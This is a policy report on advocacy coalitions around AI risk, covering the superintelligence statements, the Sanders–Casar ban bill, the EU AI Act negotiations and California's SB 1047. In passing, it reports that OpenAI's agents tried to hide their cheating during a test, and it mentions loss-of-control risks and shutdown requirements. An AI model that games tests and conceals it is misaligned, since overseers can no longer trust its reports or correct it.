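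This claim about motives belongs to a wider argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Frightening predictions could leave people less worried about biased software or lost jobs. Groups concerned with catastrophe could also take up grants, news coverage and committee time that other groups would have had. A company might benefit from either effect, but both could happen without companies planning them.

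Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different risks.

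Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is that people "consistently prioritize current threats" such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

That is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, at least for a single exposure to headlines. It provides little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was careful about this in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

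The experiments also cannot show whether organisations compete for money and legislators' time. A survey respondent can be very worried about both discrimination and extinction, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two groups, and a legislative committee that uses its only hearing for bioweapons has none left for hiring software. To test for this kind of distraction, researchers would have to follow grants, witness lists and bill texts over several years. They might find the opposite, if alarm about extinction brings new donors and reporters to AI policy as a whole. The "Stochastic Parrots" complaint was mainly about where regulators and the public debate were heading, so the survey results answer only part of it.

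In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode, then called Encode Justice, tried to avoid choosing between current and future harms by publishing a joint letter that asked for three American policies to address both. Both groups already took catastrophic risk seriously, so the letter did not show that their critics could be won over.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The third text appeared on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signers, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The signers were much more varied than the technologists of 2023. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio beside former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leader Walter Kim, and Prince Harry. The Center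 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited the chief executive of every American frontier AI company to sign, and that this time none did. In his account, the safety community now has two camps. One expects superintelligence to come anyway and wants a responsible company or country to build it first, while the other does not want anyone to race towards it. Members of both had signed the extinction statement. Tegmark thinks it useful that the new text separated them, and one reader praised it for "dissolving a conflationary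 alliance", meaning one that holds only because its members mean different things by the same words.

People who replied to Tegmark gave several reasons for not signing. An OpenAI employee thought the statement was too vague to become good law and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Someone who had signed the 2023 statement liked the condition about scientific consensus but did not want polls or votes to decide the question. Another thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Tegmark also mentions an employee of a leading company who agreed with the statement but feared for their career, although the OpenAI employee said nobody at OpenAI would suffer for signing.

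Mowshowitz also collects objections from outside the companies. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued that any practical version of the prohibition would look much less attractive than the statement, because enforcing it would need a global body with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Ball added that he would have said nothing about a statement that people should never build superintelligence. He was worried by the condition that developers first show it to be safe, since he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, was surprised, and guessed that the drafters had included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

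### What a signature commits people to

Many different laws could satisfy a short statement. A person can sign it if they find just one of those laws acceptable, and will probably have that one in mind, but to support a bill they have to accept it as written. The two groups in the two-issue model, which split over preemption, could both have signed a statement that Congress should regulate frontier AI.

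The signers of the 2025 statement had different laws in mind. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, in which a couple explain why they signed after not signing earlier appeals, describes it as a call for a pause. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising, and said that this is what big companies mean by superintelligence. Russell and Gordon-Levitt could each reasonably oppose a bill that the other would like.

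Tegmark left the terms undefined on purpose. He argues that experts can work out the wording once there is enough political will for a ban, and in his exchange with Ball he pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of statements as a first step, but leaving the terms undefined also postpones the hardest disagreements until there is a chance to pass a law, when allies may have only days to settle them.

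Some people have more to lose than others by signing a statement, even one that imposes no duties. The 2025 text required nothing of the chief executives who refused to sign it, but several of their companies had said they intended to build superintelligence, so signing would have meant calling for a ban on their own plans. They had signed the extinction statement, which didn't condemn anything in particular. The wording may not be the only reason they signed just the earlier statement, because by 2025 competition between the companies had intensified and Washington had become more hostile to regulation.

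The alliance behind the extinction statement did not last. By 2025, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were on the other side of Tegmark's dividing line. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature for the extinction statement, organised a statement calling his company unsafe.

The 2025 signers have achieved more, mainly because the Future of Life Institute kept bringing people together. In January 2026 it invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. The guests, who included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, thevergetoday reported. That March, the meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which 42 organisations endorsed. They include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the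 Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI, but no frontier AI company. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026).

A union's endorsement helps a campaign more than a celebrity's, because the union has members, staff and lobbyists. But the declaration only set out principles. Nobody has counted how many of the 134,015 people who signed the earlier statement did anything else.

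### Sanders, Bannon and the texts of 2026

In April 2026 Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", as Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported. Sanders and Bannon both spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute hosted. Sanders told the audience that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes". He wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

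Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies are moving too fast and that government should stop them. That is a shared policy core belief, and many allies on AI agree on less. They disagreed about who should act, and Trump probably could not have persuaded Xi to sign Sanders's treaty while imposing Bannon's embargo. In this report's terms, they worked in parallel and shared a stage.

Sanders also announced a bill on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they presented it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose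 an outright ban.

The bill goes well beyond the 2025 statement. Its prohibition is permanent, whereas the statement's would end once two conditions were met. The bill also covers more systems. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than outperforming all humans at essentially everything. It also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This might cover existing models, depending on how a regulator read "deceive", since OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating during a test that summer. A person could therefore sign the statement and oppose the bill without inconsistency.

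The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March but did not endorse the ban in September. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that his group wanted "a more measured approach". In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause, though Senator Elizabeth Warren backed one the day after the assembly.

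AI company employees had meanwhile asked for something much milder. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It does not ask any company to slow down. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, supported it. Willison later counted 1,324 signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to check that rivals were slowing down too.

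In September the lead legislators behind three state AI laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. They said they were turning to the companies because AI was advancing so quickly, and that an agreement would not replace legislation.

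A few company employees went further and endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. With no vote expected, most of the groups that had signed declarations against superintelligence did not yet have to decide whether they wanted this particular ban.

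## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI that was likely to pass in some form, so advocacy groups had to decide what they wanted in it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each prepared a version. The three institutions then settled their differences in closed talks called trilogues.

The Commission's draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, put duties on "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants, and put few or no duties on the rest. Digital-rights groups could work with this structure because they mostly objected to particular uses. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, joined Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others in seeking bans on biometric surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition, along with rights for people affected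 by automated decisions. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society organisations, counts 150 groups in their coalition.

The structure suited safety groups much less. A model that can write code, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions has no single use to classify, and the draft largely left such "general-purpose" AI out. The Commission's consultation a year earlier had given little warning of the problem. Lake identified clusters of belief in 326 papers from that consultation, including ones centred on rights, competitiveness and medical safety, but none centred on catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that nobody raised it, because catastrophic risk was not among the themes Lake listed for coding.

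### A shared demand before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute was the most active safety group on the Act. In its first response, in August 2021, it asked the EU to account for future risks and to strengthen fundamental rights, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*. One of its examples, which a rights group could also have used, was the tendency of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to associate Muslims with violence.

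The Future of Life Institute argued in May 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default. In an extract in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute reasoned that software can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. It also argued that without this coverage, European companies that built products on these systems would be responsible for faults they had not created and might be unable to fix.

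Rights groups agreed. In June 2022, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute complained in a joint article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, that Meta had released a language model it admitted was prone to toxic output, while the planned law made users solely responsible for the safety of such systems. In October the institute published a letter in which ten civil-society organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, asked for duties on providers of general-purpose AI before their systems reached the market. They argued that one system can underlie several hundred applications, and that any failure in it will reappear in all of them (quoted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

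The two camps coordinated openly on the October letter, five months before some of the same people opposed each other over the pause letter. The October letter was about who should be responsible for a defective product, so a group could sign it without accepting any claim about extinction.

The Council's December 2022 position provided for specific rules on general-purpose AI, as AlgorithmWatch noted, but left much of the detail for later. It also exempted providers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, probably too late to influence the text.

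### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the attention to ChatGPT "gave this clause greater visibility", but that the exemption had been a problem before. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already in the policy stream when the public noticed the problem.

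In April, Myers West and her colleague Amba Kak joined Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others in a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Gebru had rejected the Future of Life Institute's pause letter only weeks earlier, but the brief shared two demands with the institute. Both called for a definition broad enough to cover more than chatbots, and for developers to be prevented from escaping responsibility with a disclaimer. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports that the experts considered the Council's definition a good model.

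On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on very powerful AI and for international cooperation (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023). The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call it the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. The Parliament's draft put duties on the developers of "foundation models", which other companies adapt for their own products, and gave more weight to fundamental rights. Both camps therefore entered the trilogues with the Parliament largely on their side.

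It is hard to say how much of this the safety groups caused. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, credited Stanford University researchers with helping the Parliament see why it should regulate models as well as their applications (interview in Hendrix, 2023, *Europe Advances Its AI Act*).

The Future of Life Institute wanted more than the Parliament had offered. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked for accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose systems before release. They wanted providers to check who their business customers were and how those customers used the models, much as banks must vet their clients. They also wanted a new EU agency, the AI Office, which developers would have to notify of planned releases.

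The rights groups wanted live biometric identification banned from public spaces. The institute's paper, though long and detailed, does not call for a ban on biometric surveillance. It mentions live biometric identification mainly because the draft law provided for outside assessment of such systems, and the institute wanted the same for general-purpose AI. The paper does not oppose the rights groups, but by the summer of 2023 the institute was spending its effort on other issues.

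### The three-country paper

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, was working towards a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Negotiations deadlocked on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative, which they called "mandatory self-regulation", in a short paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* describes the proposal. The law would regulate general-purpose systems and their uses but not the underlying models. Model developers would follow a code of conduct that required them to publish technical information, the results of bias studies and the intended uses of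 their models. A European body would write guidelines. Developers who broke the code would face no sanctions at first.

Two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were a large part of the reason for the paper. Both governments hoped these companies would compete with the Americans. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that one of Mistral's co-founders was a former French state secretary with direct access to President Macron, and called this the most powerful lobbying a company can have. He also said that large American companies had such a bad reputation in Brussels that their opposition to a measure tended to unite politicians behind it.

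The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Advocates had about two weeks before the final trilogue. On 26 November, experts signed an open letter to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, which Atomium, a European science and democracy group, had organised. The signatories argued that governments should regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves, according to Euronews (2023). Two days later, AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would go down in history as a failure.

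Rights groups, including Avaaz and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, joined this fight with a letter that included a central demand from each camp. They asked negotiators to keep compulsory assessments of how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, and to reject the idea that voluntary codes were enough for general-purpose models. In Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*, they claimed the backing of nearly 240,000 Europeans.

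### Three days in December

The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023. Its first session lasted 22 hours and produced a provisional agreement on foundation models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* sets out the terms. All developers would have to publish a summary of their training data and make AI-generated content identifiable. Developers of the highest-risk models would also have to evaluate them, monitor systemic risks, meet cybersecurity requirements and report energy use. The three governments lost their main point, because codes would add to these rules instead of replacing them.

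Negotiators spent much of Friday on police powers. The Council's proposal, published in full in Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, would have let authorities use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation if the characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. It would also have limited the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and education. Of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, the liberal Dragoș Tudorache supported the Council's demands, at least for a time, while the social democrat Brando Benifei opposed them. The Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions.

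Meanwhile, 70 organisations and 34 individuals sent the negotiators a letter headed "Do not trade away our rights!" They wrote that no deal could be worth "legitimising digital tools of oppression" (Amnesty International, *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators*, 2023). The negotiators reached agreement shortly before midnight, after about 36 hours of talks.

| Subject | Main advocates | What they wanted | December 2023 deal |
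|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Both camps | Binding duties on all providers | Transparency for all, further duties for the riskiest |
| Outside checks on models | Safety groups | Independent certification before release | Not included |
| Live facial recognition in public | Rights groups | Full ban | Ban with exceptions for police |
| Emotion recognition | Rights groups | Full ban | Ban at work and in education only |
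| Predictive policing | Rights groups | Full ban | Ban on some predictions about individuals |
| High-risk classification | Rights groups | No way for developers to opt out | Developers may judge their own systems not to be high-risk |
| People affected by AI | Rights groups | Explanations and redress | Right to an explanation and to complain |

The safety groups came closer to what they had asked for. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on foundation models. The final Act also dropped the separate category of foundation models and regulated general-purpose AI as a whole, as Brakel and Uuk had recommended. But the stricter duties applied automatically only to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Shrishak pointed out in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* that OpenAI's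 GPT-4 was the only model known to exceed that figure at the time.

Rights groups had won much that was missing from the 2021 proposal, but their tone was bleak. In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander called the law "mostly a shell" of what Europe needed. Her colleague Ella Jakubowska objected that the EU had taken its first steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. The exceptions also gave the least protection to the people with the least power to object. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* points out that the Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition in policing and migration, but governments had those two contexts removed from the ban.

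The rights groups' position then got worse. La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* describes how the "technical" talks to turn the deal into legal text severely weakened a limit on searching stored video for faces. France tried and failed to loosen the rules on AI models in the same period. Bertuzzi (2024) reports that the operative text on models was locked, and that Belgium, the Council's new chair, gave governments a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Germany gave way after its digital minister found himself isolated in his own coalition. Italy, which was chairing the G7, wanted to avoid a dispute. All 27 governments approved the Act on 2 February 2024, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) measured the Act against the rights groups'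 joint demands and found that it fell short.

### Whether the camps cooperated, and whether anyone traded

The Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter of 8 December, and the letter did not mention foundation models. These omissions do not necessarily mean that the two camps were ignoring each other or at odds. Negotiators had provisionally settled the rules on models the day before, so the signatories had good reason to concentrate on the police. Three of them, EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, had signed the institute's letter on general-purpose AI in 2022.

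Even so, the camps disagreed about which dangers mattered most, as Fenner describes in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*. Civil society has limited room to influence EU law, so one account of the danger could have crowded out the other. This is a version of the distraction argument. In 2023 this mostly did not happen, because the two accounts led to compatible demands in different parts of the same bill, such as a ban on emotion recognition and a duty to test large models.

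On the scale set out earlier, the camps coordinated on general-purpose AI in 2022 and ran in parallel by the end of 2023. They had separate priorities, overlapping demands and little reason to attack each other. For example, AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the deal's transparency rules for general-purpose AI but had wanted stronger ones, including protection for the click workers who label data. He and the safety groups wanted the same companies regulated, partly for different reasons.

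It looks possible that governments conceded on models in exchange for policing, since the Parliament won on models on Thursday and gave ground on policing on Friday. Henning offers a simpler reason for the pressure on Friday. Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Parliament's social democrats, also supported the Council's demands for a time, and her party governed Spain, which badly wanted to announce a deal.

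The closest evidence of a link between the police exceptions and the model rules comes from France. Its economy ministry disliked the model rules, but Bertuzzi reports that its interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement and opposed holding out, as did the culture ministry, which wanted to protect rightsholders. The police exceptions probably made the Act easier for France to accept. But neither Bertuzzi nor Henning describes a bargain in which someone gave up limits on facial recognition to get model rules.

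The advocates were never offered such a bargain. They had no seat in the trilogue and no vote on the package, so no safety group had to choose publicly between its own gains and its allies' losses. The two-issue model predicts a split when groups face that choice, so the Act does not test the model's prediction. The camps' peaceful coexistence is therefore weaker evidence of solidarity than it looks.

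### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The experts had to list the "systemic risks" so that developers of the most powerful models would know which ones to assess.

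The first draft of the code of practice, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on its main list of risks, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, kept four risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk had to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list of risks for developers to consider. Rights groups and members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of rights optional. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights.

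There is a technical case for the ranking. Researchers can test a model before release to see whether it helps someone make a weapon, but discrimination depends heavily on where an employer or a welfare office uses the model, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover many of those uses. The rights groups had a good answer, which is that a biased model carries its bias into every product built on it. They had made that argument with the Future of Life Institute in 2022.

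The final Code partly reversed this change. Under it, developers should consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only the original four risks count as systemic in every case. This conflict was more direct than any in the trilogues, because a law can address separate demands in separate articles, while a ranked list has to place some harms below others. The ranking favoured the safety groups' concerns, but that does not show that they asked for rights to be demoted, and testing for weapons risks did not require demoting them.

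The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can propose its own way of doing so. The weak point for reducing catastrophic risk is that the developer mostly judges its own model, and no outside auditor has to approve a release. Brakel and Uuk identified this problem in 2023.

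### The Digital Omnibus

By the time the Code was finished, governments and companies were pressing the Commission to delay the Act. In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, published in August 2025, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now described the next twelve months as "a critical window to resist the erosion of hard-won protections". She addressed the article to civil society, journalists, researchers and activists. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. More than 120 civil-society organisations and trade unions had already urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act or the EU's data-protection rules.

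Opponents did not stop the changes to the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the changes took effect in July. Duties on high-risk uses such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement and border management were due in August 2026 but will apply from 2 December 2027. Duties on AI in the safety components of products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready.

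The defenders saved some provisions. Developers who decide that their own system is not high-risk must still register it in a public EU database, as Abreu Advogados' *AI Omnibus* notes. EDRi had called that power to self-exempt a major loophole in 2023, and registration is one of the few ways outsiders can see who uses it. The deal restored a strict test for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. It also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

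TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reported that the Omnibus left the rules on general-purpose models untouched. Political scientists find that threats bring allies together, but the Omnibus threatened mainly one camp. It postponed protections that rights groups and unions had spent years on. Safety groups cared most about the general-purpose rules, so they had little immediate reason to join a defence of the Act. The rights coalition stayed together and gained union support. It is harder to establish that the two camps, which had worked on the Act separately, united to defend it.

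Safety groups did have a longer-term reason to help the rights groups. A legislature that reopens one half of a law to help industry compete can reopen the other half later, and France had asked as early as February 2024 for a review of the threshold that determines which models face the strictest rules. A safety group that expected such a review would want the support of the rights groups' 150 organisations. But that would mean using staff time and goodwill in 2026 on the rights groups' deadlines, with no promise of help in return.

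## California's SB 1047, 2024

In California, outside organisations can "sponsor" a state bill, which usually means working on its text and campaigning for it. Advocacy groups could therefore help write the law, whereas in Brussels they had commented on one that officials drafted. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with who benefits from the economy. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

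FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill, and all three sponsors still supported the last one. Their coalition apparently held together, but the bill failed anyway. This conclusion may change depending on how much pressure the coalition faced and whether a different coalition could have persuaded Newsom.

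### What the bill required

As of June 2024, SB 1047 applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence, and ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The bill also applied to models made by fine-tuning or further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

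The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill left biased hiring software, lost jobs and faked videos to other bills.

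Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess the danger and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and could not punish employees who took concerns to the state. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

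A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee all this. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

### Three sponsors and a public computer

The bill also contained a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter whose writer supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign, credits the idea to Economic Security California Action. According to the newsletter, "someone made some kind of deal", and the bill included what both this group and the safety groups wanted.

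CalCompute therefore looks like a side payment, a provision that wins over a partner who does not value the main aim enough to join without it. But the evidence for a bargain is one second-hand remark, and the group seems to have liked the rest of the bill too. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the group's director, Teri Olle, as saying it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spoke about models becoming more powerful and the need to reduce critical harm. They backed the same bill for different reasons, as allies in the clean food movement had.

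The bill's commitment to CalCompute also shrank. A marked-up summary of the August amendments in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the bill had required the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create the cluster. The final version called only for a consortium to design it, and only if the legislature later provided money. Economic Security California Action stayed anyway, which suggests that CalCompute was not its only reason for joining.

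People could also move between the sponsors. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for Encode on the 2026 federal bill, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund during the SB 1047 campaign.

The bill later gained other supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Consumer Watchdog. The union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in favour of it, although according to Astral Codex Ten the letter was mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. A later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with existential risk. Dean Ball, the policy writer who later objected to the superintelligence statement, says that Encode recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, and that some of them supported the bill even though they dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. Employees of the leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign.

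Elon Musk's endorsement was useful because opponents in Silicon Valley had presented the bill as an attempt by meddling Democrats to stop progress, and they could not easily describe him that way. His company xAI was the only large developer to back the bill without Anthropic's reservations.

The alliance behind SB 1047 was diverse, but its members never faced the choice that divides them in the two-issue model, because a state bill does not involve trading away state authority. An actor who wanted limits on AI and a researcher who feared bioweapons could both support the bill without giving anything up.

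### Opponents and missing allies

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, already opposed the bill in June. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes "rare intense pushback" from Google and Amazon under their own names. It was rare because such companies usually leave opposing bills to trade groups.

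In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener, the bill's author, replied that he would welcome a strong federal safety law that preempted his own bill, but that passing one would be "an uphill fight". Preemption was hypothetical in 2024, which made it easier to accept. His answer still suggests that he cared more about having a rule than about which government wrote it, and many of the people defending state laws in 2026 would have disagreed with him.

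The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's global lead in technology.

Open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can download and change it, had a more specific complaint. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy this community. She was mistaken about this, because developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled themselves, according to the committee's analysis. Li had also founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, according to an article quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

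Liability was a better argument against the bill. Under the June text, a developer remained responsible for its model even after someone else had retrained it, as long as the retraining used less than nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), whereas leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. A company could watch for such changes only if it kept its weights private, so the bill would have given the largest developers a reason to stop publishing theirs.

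Members of Congress repeated this argument. Eight California Democrats, among them Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it, citing Li as California's top AI academic. After the legislature amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, saying it had improved but should still not pass. They thought the tests it relied on were too immature for a law, and that the way to stop biological and chemical weapons was to control the physical tools for making them. They liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but these provisions did not change their position.

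Lofgren and Eshoo also complained that the bill addressed "speculative misuse" rather than demonstrable harms such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They said many of the bill's assumptions were contradicted by the October 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee of Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots." Bender testified before the bill existed, so her testimony is not evidence that she opposed it. But the dispute over the pause letter had supplied arguments that members of Congress could now use against a safety bill, and their letter had more influence in Sacramento than an academic dispute would have had.

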